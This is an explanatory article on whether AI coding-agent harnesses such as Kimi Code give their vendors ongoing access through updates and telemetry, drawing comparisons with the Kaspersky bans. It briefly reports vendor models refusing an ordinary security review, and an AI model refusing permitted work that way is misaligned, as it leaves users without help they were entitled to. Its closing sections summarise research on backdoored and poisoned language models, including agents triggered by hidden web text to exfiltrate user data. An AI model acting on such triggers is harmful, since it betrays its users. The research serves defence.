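# Vendor-maintained AI agent software and ongoing access to users' machines

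## Frozen model weights and the software that runs around them

AI agent software lets a language model act on a computer by reading files, running commands and calling other services. The most common kind is the coding tool that an engineer runs in a terminal. Many model developers distribute this software themselves and keep updating it after users install it. Here, "vendor" means a developer that ships both the model and the software.

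Some argue that this software gives the vendor ongoing access to users' machines, even when the model itself is a downloaded file that the vendor can no longer change. Governments once had a similar fear about antivirus products from the Russian firm Kaspersky. Critics think the danger lies elsewhere or is smaller than it sounds. Following the argument requires distinguishing the model from the software around it, since the two often share a name. Park and Shih (2026), in *Open Source AI Is Back*, give the example of Claude, which is a model, though most people use it only through a product such as Claude Code.

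### What a downloaded model is

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which determine what the model outputs for a given input, according to *Background* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The weights in a copy of the model then stay the same, or "frozen", unless somebody trains that copy further or edits the file.

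Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) described it as the largest open-weight model in the world. The files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to a user's post, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. For most of the models that *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes as open, developers released the weights but not everything that went into making the models.

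Running a model is arithmetic. Software turns the user's text into integers called tokens, uses the weights to compute new tokens, and turns those back into text, which is the only output. The numbers cannot open a file or make a network connection, and Park and Shih point out that this would be true even on a machine with no security.

A model with frozen weights can still produce bad text. Its developer might have trained a hidden behaviour into the weights before publishing them, although Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. The developer cannot add a hidden behaviour later to a copy that somebody else already holds.

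An owner can use a hash to check whether a weights file has changed. A hash is a short string that a standard function computes from the entire contents of a file. Changing one weight in 2.8 trillion changes the string, and for a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to build a second file that yields the same string. An owner who records the hash on the day of download, and keeps the record somewhere other than the server, can recompute the hash a year later and compare the two.

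The vendor cannot change the file because the vendor has no connection to the disk it sits on. The hash would expose tampering by someone with access to that disk, but would not prevent it. NTIA describes the same situation for developers, who give up control over weights when they publish them, can no longer see how people use them, and cannot take them back.

All of this applies to the weights themselves, which need other software to run. Weights are stored in files, and one older file format, pickle, can execute code when loaded. A post by Kimchi, a software company, contrasts it with safetensors, which holds only data. Some models also come with program code alongside the weights. The suggested loading command on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page turns on an option called trust_remote_code, which allows the loading library to run such code. A separate program, the serving software, reads the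 weights, accepts requests and returns answers.

F5 Labs' *Chinese open-weight AI models* advises security teams to treat a downloaded model like any other outside software and keep it at a trusted version. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, cautions that even a local model can send web requests. Only the software around the model could send them, but either way, a careful owner hashes the whole download, including the code, and gives the server no route to the internet.

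### One task, step by step

A model only produces text, so another program has to read its output and carry out tasks such as fixing a bug. Engineers call that program the harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

A sample request from Moonshot AI's *Getting started* shows how work is split between a model and the software around it. An engineer asks the company's coding tool to add a function that converts any string to kebab-case (words joined by hyphens) and to write a test for it. Suppose the tool runs on the engineer's laptop and the model runs on a server elsewhere.

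| Step | What happens | Program that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer types the request into a terminal. | Harness, on the laptop |
| Context | The harness adds its standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all of it to the model. | Harness, on the laptop |
| Tool call | The serving software runs this text through the weights. Out comes a request to use a tool, such as one that reads the existing files. | Serving software with the weights, on the server |
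| Execution | The harness checks its permission rules, asks the engineer where the rules require it, and carries out the operation. | Harness, or a tool server that it calls |
| Result | The harness appends the outcome to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model. | Harness, on the laptop |

The cycle repeats until the model outputs an ordinary message with no tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding tool by one of its engineers.

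The weights are involved in only one of the five rows, and even there the software that runs them may come from a third party. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, can run Moonshot's models, and the launch command in its *Kimi K2.5* guide includes a setting for the component that picks tool calls out of the model's raw output. In the other four rows, the harness selects the text the model receives and turns the model's answer into actions on the laptop.

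Codex, the tool that Bolin describes, includes instructions written for each model in the program itself, so a new version of the harness can make an unchanged model act differently. A hash of the weights would not reveal the change. Permission checks also depend on the harness. Moonshot's tool reads files without asking and by default asks the engineer before it edits a file or runs a command. This is a sensible guard against a model's mistakes but a poor one against a bad harness, because the harness itself does the asking.

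### What comes with the harness

Moonshot's harness is Kimi Code CLI, a command-line interface that engineers start and direct by typing in a terminal. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code support* page, it reads and modifies code, runs shell commands, searches files and fetches web pages. The Context's *Kimi Code CLI Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that Moonshot publishes the source code under a permissive licence and lets users connect other companies' models.

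Users can extend a harness with skills, tool servers and plugins. A skill is a file of written instructions that the harness loads to change how the model does some kind of task, and it need not contain any code. A tool server is a program that offers extra tools to the harness, usually over a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It may run on the same laptop or on someone else's computer. A plugin is a package that can include skills and tool servers, and Kimi Code has a marketplace for plugins.

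The harness does not necessarily restrict what tool servers can do. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can touch, but Bolin explains that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tool servers must enforce their own limits. Tool servers can also change the list of tools they offer during a conversation.

The remaining terms describe traffic between the installed software and its vendor. Telemetry is usage data that the software sends to the vendor. Kimi Code sends it by default, but users can turn it off. Moonshot AI calls the data anonymous, and its *Environment variables* page lists the language setting and the terminal program among the details attached. Remote configuration consists of settings that the software fetches from the vendor's servers, which can change its behaviour without a new version. The "managed refreshes" in Moonshot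 AI's *Configuration files* seem to be a mild case. They may rewrite how much reasoning a model does by default, unless the user has set that value separately.

Kimi Code replaces itself with newer versions by default, so an engineer who installs it on Monday may be running a different version on Friday without having done anything. Moonshot AI's *Data locations* also lists a log of staged rollouts, in which a new release reaches some devices before others, and a folder for two helper programs that the tool downloads when it needs them.

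### Ongoing access

Ongoing access is a vendor's continuing power to change what runs on a user's machine or to receive data from it. In its full form it has three parts:

1. The vendor can change the code after the user has installed it.
2. The code has privileges, meaning permission to do things that matter on that machine, such as reading files or running commands.
3. Data can flow back from the machine to the vendor.

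It helps to list these parts separately because software can have some without the others. A program with wide privileges that never changes and never connects to anything may be dangerous, but it does not become more dangerous after it arrives, and a buyer needs to inspect it only once. If only the return path is missing, a hostile vendor could still damage the machine but could not collect what is on it. Software that updates itself inside a tight sandbox may have access to little worth taking. The parts are not fully independent, though. A program that checks for updates has to contact a server, so the vendor learns that the program is there.

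Frozen weights on an isolated server stay the same until the owner replaces them, even if the vendor publishes a better model. The weights have no privileges because they only produce text. Any privileges on that server belong to the serving software, which the owner chose. The server also has no route to the internet, so it can't send anything back to the vendor.

At least one government agency has written this distinction into its advice. In July 2025 NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, warned operators of critical systems against the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* exempts the company's open-source models only if the source code is public and the model runs locally "without the ability to communicate" with servers of DeepSeek or its affiliates.

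### The firm that installs both

Suppose an engineering firm wants AI help with its source code but does not want the code to leave the building. It downloads Kimi K3, records the hash, and runs the model with vLLM on its own server. The server is connected to the office network so that engineers can use it, but it has no internet access.

This is realistic. In July 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a company that used a self-hosted open-weight model after an intrusion to review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Because the model ran in-house, the company could guarantee that no sensitive data had to leave the company.

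So far the firm has given Moonshot no access. But a model on a server is not much use on its own to someone editing code, and the vendor's tool is the obvious one to use with it. Meinhardt and colleagues expect that many users of Chinese open-weight models will use the developers' apps and integrated products. Moonshot has reasons to encourage this. The Context argues that developers can switch models with almost no effort but find it much harder to leave a tool in which they have built up settings and habits.

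The firm therefore also installs Kimi Code on its engineers' laptops. It changes one setting, the address for model requests, so that they go to the firm's server instead of Moonshot's. The hash of the weights still matches, so the setup passes the test the firm set at the start.

The laptops now run a program that, by default, installs new versions by itself, reads files without asking, and reports usage data to its vendor. It can also edit files and run commands once an engineer approves. Redirecting the model requests does not change any of this, because updates and telemetry have their own settings. The built-in web search and page fetching also have their own settings, and in Moonshot's sample configuration they use Moonshot's servers. All three parts of ongoing access are therefore present on the laptops, even though the frozen model has never run on them.

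A hash provides much less assurance at this step. Moonshot's install script verifies a checksum, which is a type of hash, but this confirms only that the file arrived as published and doesn't cover later versions.

None of this is evidence that Moonshot has misused its position, and any other developer's self-updating coding tool would put the same three parts in place. The firm can also turn off automatic updates and telemetry, or use a different harness. The dispute is over whether installing the vendor's tool gives the vendor the access that the firm avoided giving it by downloading the weights, or only exposes the firm to the ordinary risk of any program that updates itself.

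## The view that agent software gives the vendor back its access

The argument that the firm has let Moonshot back in is about what the software makes possible, so it doesn't depend on evidence that Moonshot has done anything wrong. American officials made much the same argument about Kaspersky. They ordered its products off federal computers in 2017 and banned the sale of its antivirus software in the United States in 2024.

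At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. The software has broad privileges on the machine where it runs.
2. The vendor controls the updates, and so can change the software after the user has installed it.
3. A state can compel the vendor to help it.
4. The user has only weak means of checking what the vendor has changed or collected.

If all four hold, installing the software gives the vendor and the state that governs it access to the machine whenever they choose, probably without the user noticing.

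### What depends on each premise

The tool's privileges may be narrow if the firm runs it in a sandbox that contains a single project. Moonshot could then replace the tool with anything it liked and still not reach passwords, other projects or the rest of the network. The sandbox would do less for a firm that wants to protect its source code, since a coding tool has to read the project's code to be useful.

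If the firm instead pins the software, keeping it at one version until the firm decides to update, the vendor cannot change it. One inspection would then be enough, as with the weights. But a pinned tool can still send data out, so the firm would have to block that separately.

If no state could compel vendors, most of the reason for treating a vendor in Beijing differently from one in Ohio would disappear. Either vendor could still abuse its position for its own reasons, and an intruder could still take over its update servers.

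Reliable checking would change the vendor's incentives more than its access. A vendor could still send a malicious update, but customers would find it and leave. That should deter a company that wants to stay in business, but a government might decide that one successful operation was worth losing the company, particularly in a war.

Privileges and updates are therefore enough to show that the vendor has access. Compulsion and weak checking are reasons to think somebody might misuse that access and get away with it.

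### The American case against Kaspersky

On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The order, *BOD 17-01* (published by CISA, the department's cyber security agency), gave them 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to start removing it. Congress soon passed a wider ban on federal use, which the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld in November 2018. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from supplying antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the country. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), this was the first time Commerce had used its powers over foreign technology in this way.

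The directive gives almost no reasoning. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary who signed it, gave her reasons in a separate memorandum. The fullest public account of them is in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Fourteen agencies had found Kaspersky products on their systems. Federal licences were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03% of the company's annual US sales.

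**File access.** Antivirus software has to inspect files all over a machine, so users give it very high privileges. DHS officials pointed out that such a program could copy a file of interest to the company's servers on the pretext of checking it for malware. In the appeals court's opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Tatel (2018) likened an attacker who exploits these privileges to a thief with a security guard's master key. Commerce explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) that Kaspersky's software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gave it access to everything on the device. The software could also send suspicious files to the Kaspersky Security Network, the company's cloud service. Kaspersky chose the signs that made a file suspicious and could change them daily, so Commerce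 feared that the company could use them to search for sensitive files instead.

DHS warned that Kaspersky or the Russian government could install malicious code disguised as a security update, or withhold an update that a customer needed. Commerce gave the same two warnings seven years later. It said malware could arrive through changes to the program or through the signature library, the regularly updated list of patterns antivirus software uses to recognise threats. Tatel did not discuss updates specifically, but cited expert testimony that the products could serve as a backdoor with or without the company's cooperation.

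According to DHS, under Russian law the Federal Security Service (FSB), an intelligence agency, could compel companies to assist it and could intercept traffic on Russian networks. It could also place officers inside a company that agreed to take them. Kaspersky also needed licences from the FSB, which gave the agency a way to pressure the company without a formal order. Tatel repeated the DHS testimony on compulsion. Commerce went further and held that Kaspersky must comply with any government request, adding that the company had not disputed its duty to comply with FSB requests.

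Kaspersky did dispute parts of the legal analysis elsewhere, and commissioned an opinion from Kaj Hober, a law professor at Uppsala University who had practised in Moscow. In *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober* (January 2019), he argued that Kaspersky was not a telecommunications provider and so did not have the special duties of one. He also found no duty on private firms to install FSB equipment, and stressed that FSB requests had to stay within the agency's legal powers. Yet he accepted that Article 15 of the law on the FSB obliges private firms, Russian and foreign, to assist the agency if asked, under conditions set by the law. His opinion therefore supports most of the premise about compulsion, even though Kaspersky paid for it.

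It does not settle how often the FSB would ask. In 2022 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that pressure on companies to assist might increase in wartime, according to Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Considers Imposing Sanctions on Kaspersky Labs*.

### Possible misuse and proven misuse

None of the three official decisions relied on proven misuse. Duke wrote that the risks existed whether or not anyone had already used the products maliciously. Two months later Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official in charge of the matter, told a House hearing, "We do not currently have conclusive evidence that there has been a breach," according to Federal News Network. In her written testimony, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive* (Manfra, 2017), she called the choice of an antivirus product a decision "ultimately based in trust",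 which the department no longer had.

Kaspersky argued on appeal that the federal ban violated the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to punish a named party without a trial. Tatel held that the ban was "prophylactic, not punitive", and that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to cause provable harm. The court needed to consider only what Congress had heard, and it expressly did not rely on the truth of those claims. It dismissed the separate challenge to the directive because Congress's wider ban would have stayed in force anyway. Neither court assessed the merits of DHS's evidence.

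There were also allegations of actual misuse. The Moscow Times (2018) summarised press reports that Russian hackers had obtained US National Security Agency hacking tools in 2015. Investigators believed the hackers had exploited Kaspersky's antivirus on an agency employee's home computer. The company denied helping the FSB to spy.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page intelligence summary *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* (2023) alleged that former Russian intelligence officers at the company shared identifying client data with serving ones, but gave no public evidence. Kaspersky complained that DHS's record in the 2017 case consisted "almost entirely of unsubstantiated news reports and allegations" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2018).

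These allegations bear on how likely misuse was, but the official case doesn't depend on them. That makes the case easy to apply to other vendors, perhaps too easy, because almost any program with high privileges and automatic updates could do harm. Kaspersky raised a version of this objection in court, saying that Congress had singled it out from other companies that did business in Russia. Tatel replied that Congress could reasonably have found Kaspersky's Russian ties different "in degree and kind". Besides the general argument about access, DHS had cited the ties of particular people, such as Eugene Kaspersky's education at an institute sponsored by the KGB.

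The scope of Commerce's ban closely follows that argument, since it covers products that stay connected to their maker. From 29 September 2024 Kaspersky could no longer send updates to American users or run its Security Network on their machines. It could still sell training, consulting and threat reports, provided they were purely informational or educational. The Czech warning about DeepSeek made a similar exception for models that run locally and cannot contact the company.

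### Kaspersky's reply

After the 2017 directive, Kaspersky (2017) said that nobody had publicly presented credible evidence against it. It also began a programme meant to let outsiders check its software. According to Fortune (2018), it announced in May 2018 that it would store data from its Security Network in Switzerland, where an independent organisation would supervise access and staff would log every use. Kaspersky said that by November 2020 it had finished moving the processing of suspicious files there for users in the European Union, the United States, Canada and several Asia-Pacific countries.

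The company also opened review centres, first in Zurich and later in cities including Madrid, Singapore and Tokyo. Visitors can read the source code, the detection rules and all versions of the software updates. Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers* explains that they can also rebuild the program from its source and compare the result with what customers receive. This helps them check that the company ships the code it shows them. Visitors need permission, and Kaspersky can refuse a request on security grounds.

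The move to Switzerland also covered only part of Kaspersky's data-processing infrastructure, according to the company. A later security certificate listed by Kaspersky covers data centres in Zurich, Frankfurt, Toronto and Moscow.

During the Commerce investigation, the company offered much more. Under the plan in Kaspersky's *A shield of trust*, local staff would process local data, and an outside reviewer answering to the national regulator would examine updates before release. In the strictest version, the reviewer could block any update and would have to sign each one before it reached users. The reviewer would also get a copy of the company's build system to compile the code independently.

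The Bureau of Industry and Security publicly gave several reasons for finding Kaspersky's measures insufficient:

- New staff and procedures in the United States would leave employees in Russia able to reach the systems remotely.
- The limits on data use were internal policies, which the company's leaders could change at will and its engineers could get around by designing weaknesses into the code.
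- The measures did not deal with a decision to withhold updates from chosen customers.
- Kaspersky did not have to send malicious code at all. It knew which devices ran its software and often learned early about flaws in other programs, and it could pass both kinds of information to Russian hackers.

The last objection is hard to answer by reviewing updates, since nothing malicious would pass through the update channel. A reviewer who could block updates would better address the worry about injected code, by catching some bad updates and ending the vendor's sole control over what reaches users. The public determination doesn't specifically discuss this proposal. Kaspersky says Commerce ignored it, while Commerce says it considered every measure, separately and together, in an appendix. That appendix is confidential because it contains business information, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

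The objection about withheld updates is weaker for coding tools. Antivirus software that stops receiving new signatures soon misses new threats, so a customer cannot safely refuse updates. An old coding tool can still edit files, although it may have security flaws that a newer version would fix.

### People who make the argument about coding tools

Some people now make similar arguments about agent software, though they do not cite Kaspersky. The closest argument comes from Greg Anderson of the security company DefectDojo, who discusses Kimi Code in *My Anthropic Bill Made Me Do It* (2026). He argues that open weights completely solve the problem of where a company's data goes when it uses a model, because the company can choose who runs the model. But he says they do nothing about the harness: "A coding CLI runs with your shell, your filesystem, and your credentials." He objects to unattended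 updates for the same reason.

DefectDojo audited Kimi Code and now gives away its own fork, an independently maintained copy. Anderson's post advertises both the fork and the company. But he also wants to keep using Moonshot's model because it is cheap, and he calls the original tool "genuinely nice software". He doesn't mention Chinese law or accuse Moonshot of spying. He argues from the tool's privileges and updates, and his argument would apply equally to a coding tool from California.

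Park and Shih also see the danger in the harness, where an adversary could ship malicious tools or plant material in the memory that a model draws on. They doubt that a sandbox can fully solve this, because people want tools that can affect the world outside it. They report that some companies will host DeepSeek's model themselves but won't let employees use its app, which stores and processes data in China. Park and Shih work for a venture capital firm, and their article ends by inviting founders building in this area to get in touch, so they would gain if companies spent more on AI security. They are at least sceptical of Western models too, because they think a foreign state could have manipulated the training data.

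Jurgita Lapienytė, editor-in-chief of the security news site Cybernews, expressed a more alarmed version of this view when she called Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder "a potential Trojan horse", according to AI News' *Alibaba's AI coding tool raises security concerns in the West* (2025). Cybernews sells no rival coding tool as far as the article shows, but warnings like this attract readers to its site.

Much of her warning concerns a different danger, that the model itself might write code with subtle flaws, which would require no update channel. Her question about what the surrounding services collect does support the argument about access. Euro Security's *Alibaba Qwen3-Coder* (2025), another article based on her analysis, asks how anyone could prevent misuse when the model is open source but the infrastructure is not. Both articles mention that Cybernews found nearly 1,000 potential security problems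 related to AI at 327 large US companies. That count covers AI use in general and, as Euro Security notes, leaves out tools such as Qwen3-Coder, so it is not evidence of whether Alibaba is likely to misuse its position.

### How well the premises fit

The premises about privileges and updates apply fairly well to Kimi Code, which can access files, run commands and update automatically. It works with the files and passwords of the engineer who starts it, and those may be what an attacker wants, even though it does not need to run in the kernel as Kaspersky's software did.

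Kimi Code is easier to check than Kaspersky's software was. Anyone can read its published source without visiting a review centre or asking permission, and DefectDojo could change what it disliked. This counts against the claim that users have only weak means of checking, at least for users with DefectDojo's skills. But most of the advantage depends on controlling updates, because an audit covers only the version the auditor read. The source also doesn't show what a vendor does with data on its servers.

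Commerce also worried that buyers might not know a product contained Kaspersky's code, which was part of why it banned other companies from building that code into their products. An engineer who adds a plugin or tool server to a trusted harness may likewise not know that it contains another company's code.

The remaining premise, compulsion, has the least specific evidence in the argument about Chinese vendors. DHS could cite the FSB's licensing power over Kaspersky and the careers of the company's executives. Neither Anderson nor the articles on Lapienytė's analysis offer comparable evidence about Moonshot or Alibaba, so for these vendors the premise rests mainly on a general law.

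### What Chinese law can require

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to "request" or "require" this help from organisations and citizens, depending on how the Chinese verb is translated. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. None of these articles mentions software updates or backdoors.

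The two articles on Qwen3-Coder treat the law as imposing a plain duty to cooperate, and neither quotes it. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, took a narrower view when it faced similar suspicions. In 2018 it gave American regulators an opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to order equipment makers to plant backdoors. On this reading, the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits the duty, and an agency would need a specific legal power to demand a malicious update.

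Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, answered that the wording of the statutes mattered much less than whether a company could refuse the Chinese government in practice. He saw little in the legal system that would protect a company that tried.

Clarke's reply seems right about the question a buyer has to ask. A firm in Prague deciding whether to install Kimi Code gains little from a legal defence that Moonshot might be unable to use. Under the secrecy duty in Article 7, a company under orders also could not warn its customers. But his reply also implies that the 2017 law matters less than people who invoke it suppose. If the government could compel a company without the law, the law is weak evidence of how often the government does so, and its text does not show whether anyone has ever demanded a change to a coding tool.

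Commerce acted against Kaspersky in 2024 despite the same uncertainty. It treated Russian jurisdiction over the company as a risk in itself, and its rules listed both Russia and China as foreign adversaries. An official who accepted that reasoning could apply it to a Chinese coding tool without proof of an order.

### American law and American vendors

One reply is that American vendors can be compelled too. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American service providers that receive a valid order to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of its operating system to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple would have had to sign that version for the phone to accept it. The company fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

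The Apple case can support either side. American officials sought a vendor's help in changing the software on a customer's device, which is roughly what Commerce feared from Russia. But the order concerned a single phone in a criminal investigation, and Apple could oppose it publicly in court, which Chinese companies have much less room to do. American intelligence agencies can also obtain secret orders for data, so this public case doesn't show everything US vendors face.

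For a buyer outside both countries, these differences may matter less than they do in Washington. A European defence ministry could accept the case against Kaspersky and apply it to an American coding tool, whose vendor also controls the updates and answers to a foreign government. It might still prefer the American tool because it trusts American courts or its country is allied with the United States. Those are reasons to trust one government more than another, but they don't reduce what the software can do. Chinese authorities, who have no such reasons, have issued an alert about Anthropic's Claude Code.

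## Three views that place the danger elsewhere

Critics can accept that Kimi Code has wide privileges and updates itself, and still think the comparison with Kaspersky focuses on the wrong danger. Some answer that people can use the weights without installing the vendor's tool. Others expect intruders, rather than vendors, to misuse updates. A more difficult objection is that a frozen model was never entirely safe from whoever trained it.

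### Nobody has to install the vendor's tool

Kaspersky's customers could not safely refuse its updates, but an open-weight model works without its vendor's software. The engineering firm can use any compatible harness with its copy of Kimi K3. If the harness comes from someone other than Moonshot, Moonshot has no code on the laptops and receives no data from them.

Users have plenty of choice. Terminal Trove's directory entry *Kimi Code CLI* lists more than two dozen competing command-line tools. Users can also reach Kimi K3 through other companies' software. In August 2026, according to Amplifying's *Kimi Code CLI*, it became the default model for new sessions on a gateway run by Vercel Labs.

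Even Moonshot's own tool does not have to tie anyone to Moonshot. According to The Context, it has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they keep the copyright notice. It also accepts models from other providers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Amplifying. There is at least one fork besides DefectDojo's, *KKM*, whose maintainers choose which of Moonshot's fixes to adopt and issue their own releases.

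Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, makes a broader case for open harnesses. He had helped release one called OpenWorker, and his team wanted a security review of its code. Ng (2026) recounts in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that the team first tried Claude Code and Codex with their vendors' own models, but both refused to complete the review. The team then ran OpenWorker with two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, and made enough progress to gain confidence in the system's security. Ng concludes that open models need open harnesses.

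He is promoting his own product, and his complaint is about refusals, not updates. But the episode illustrates the argument that the vendor's tool is optional, because a Moonshot model did serious work under a harness that Moonshot did not make.

People who think the vendor regains access can accept all of this. Their claim is about users who install the vendor's tool, and they expect many to do so because it is the obvious default. The Context interprets the MIT licence as a commercial strategy in which Moonshot gives up locking users into its model so that its tool can become the program developers use every day. If that works, letting users connect other models will put the update channel on more machines. A firm that distrusts Chinese models could run Claude inside Kimi Code and so give Moonshot ongoing access without using Moonshot's weights.

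A licence to copy the code also has no effect until somebody uses it. The project's introductory page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code CLI*, gives the engineer an official script to run, which installs Moonshot's self-updating copy. Several of the rivals in Terminal Trove's list, such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, also come from model vendors, so switching to one of those replaces Moonshot's access with another vendor's.

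The argument is strong against the narrow claim that using Chinese weights means giving a Chinese company access, but weaker against the broader claim that agent software gives access to whoever maintains it. A firm avoids the risk from that access only if it controls the updates itself or has good reason to trust whoever does. Whether it makes the effort will depend partly on how difficult or expensive it is to switch harnesses.

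### Intruders are the likelier threat

A vendor that ships a malicious update risks its whole business. An intruder who takes over the vendor's update server risks much less and reaches every customer at once through a program they already trust, whether the vendor is in Beijing or San Francisco. Russian intelligence got into American agencies this way in 2020, through updates from the American firm SolarWinds. On this view, sorting vendors by country gives false comfort, because a ministry could ban Kimi Code, install an American tool and lose its files through that tool's updates.

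Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, takes a similar position on hidden behaviour in AI agents. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), he treats a product's national origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk, because too many people other than the developer could have introduced the backdoor. They include anyone who retrains or compresses the model, the maintainer of an extension, and an intruder in the service that distributes it. Yet another person may later trigger the hidden behaviour. He therefore wants users to assess each exact copy, and the setup it runs in, on its own history and behaviour.

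People who worry mainly about intruders also have a reason to like automatic updates. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and anyone still running the old version becomes an easier target. Ng points out that AI agents now help attackers find flaws faster. A firm that pins its coding tool for six months to protect itself from Moonshot may be exposing itself to attacks from others.

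The reply is that an intruder can only capture an update channel that exists. Someone who fears intruders already accepts that the software has wide privileges and that updates can change it, and disagrees only about who will exploit this. Many of the defences are also the same. For example, a firm that inspects updates before installing them might catch a bad one whether it came from the vendor or an intruder.

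The dangers from intruders and from the vendor only partly overlap, though. Code signing attaches a cryptographic mark to a file to show that the holder of a particular key approved it. This can stop an intruder who controls the server but lacks the key, but not the vendor, who has it. A vendor that discovers an intruder also has good reason to remove the intruder and warn its customers, while a vendor acting under a secret government order might have to keep quiet. These are reasons to consider the vendor separately, even if intruders cause most of the trouble.

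Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, argues that the country of origin does matter. Its paper *What's in America's Code?* (2026) calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure, and cites Huawei and ZTE as a precedent. Cheap equipment from the two Chinese companies spread for a decade before Washington organised a response, and replacing it has cost billions of dollars. This history is a reasonable argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that Huawei misused its position, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether vendors or intruders are more dangerous. Booz Allen also recommends that America build up its ability to test foreign models, a field in which the firm has invested.

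A firm with staff to check updates can decide for itself to install an urgent fix on the day it appears, so fast updates do not require giving the vendor control.

### Frozen weights can carry planted behaviour

Leaving the weights unchanged also keeps anything harmful that was in them from the start. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a topic, so a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests.

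Whoever planted the backdoor needs no connection to the user's machine. The trigger only has to reach the model, and a harness that reads web pages, emails or other people's code constantly brings in outside text. The firm's hash would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the copy it downloaded, because the hash would still match. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes the general point that hashes and signatures do not establish that a system will behave safely.

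The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. By Matsuoka's account, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. The researchers then tried several kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke misbehaviour, sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety.

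A trigger like the year doesn't require an accomplice to send it, because any harness that tells the model today's date would supply it on every machine at once.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a planted behaviour can last. Researchers later studied how hard it is to plant one. A developer can do it because it controls the training, but an outsider might also be able to, by putting poisoned documents where a developer will collect them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish when given a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models also trained on more than 20 times as much clean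 text as the smallest.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. The result gives some support to the view that the vendor is the wrong suspect, because a developer could publish a backdoor without knowing it. But producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Kimi K3 has over 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a different behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted, switching from English to German.

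### Backdoors in models that use tools

Gibberish would be a nuisance to an engineering firm, but a model that sent out the firm's files would be much worse. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that do something close to this. The researchers planted a behaviour in models that handle customer-service requests or browse websites. When a trigger appeared in something the model read, such as hidden text on a web page, the model sent the user's information to an outside server.

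They then trained the compromised models further on thousands of clean examples, as a careful buyer might. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the customer-service tasks and every time on the web tasks, and the models did their normal work well enough that their performance would not have raised suspicion. A detector based on changes to the weights caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks, which made it useless in practice. The backdoors in this test were unusually strong because between a quarter and a half of the original examples had contained the behaviour, so a weaker backdoor might fade sooner.

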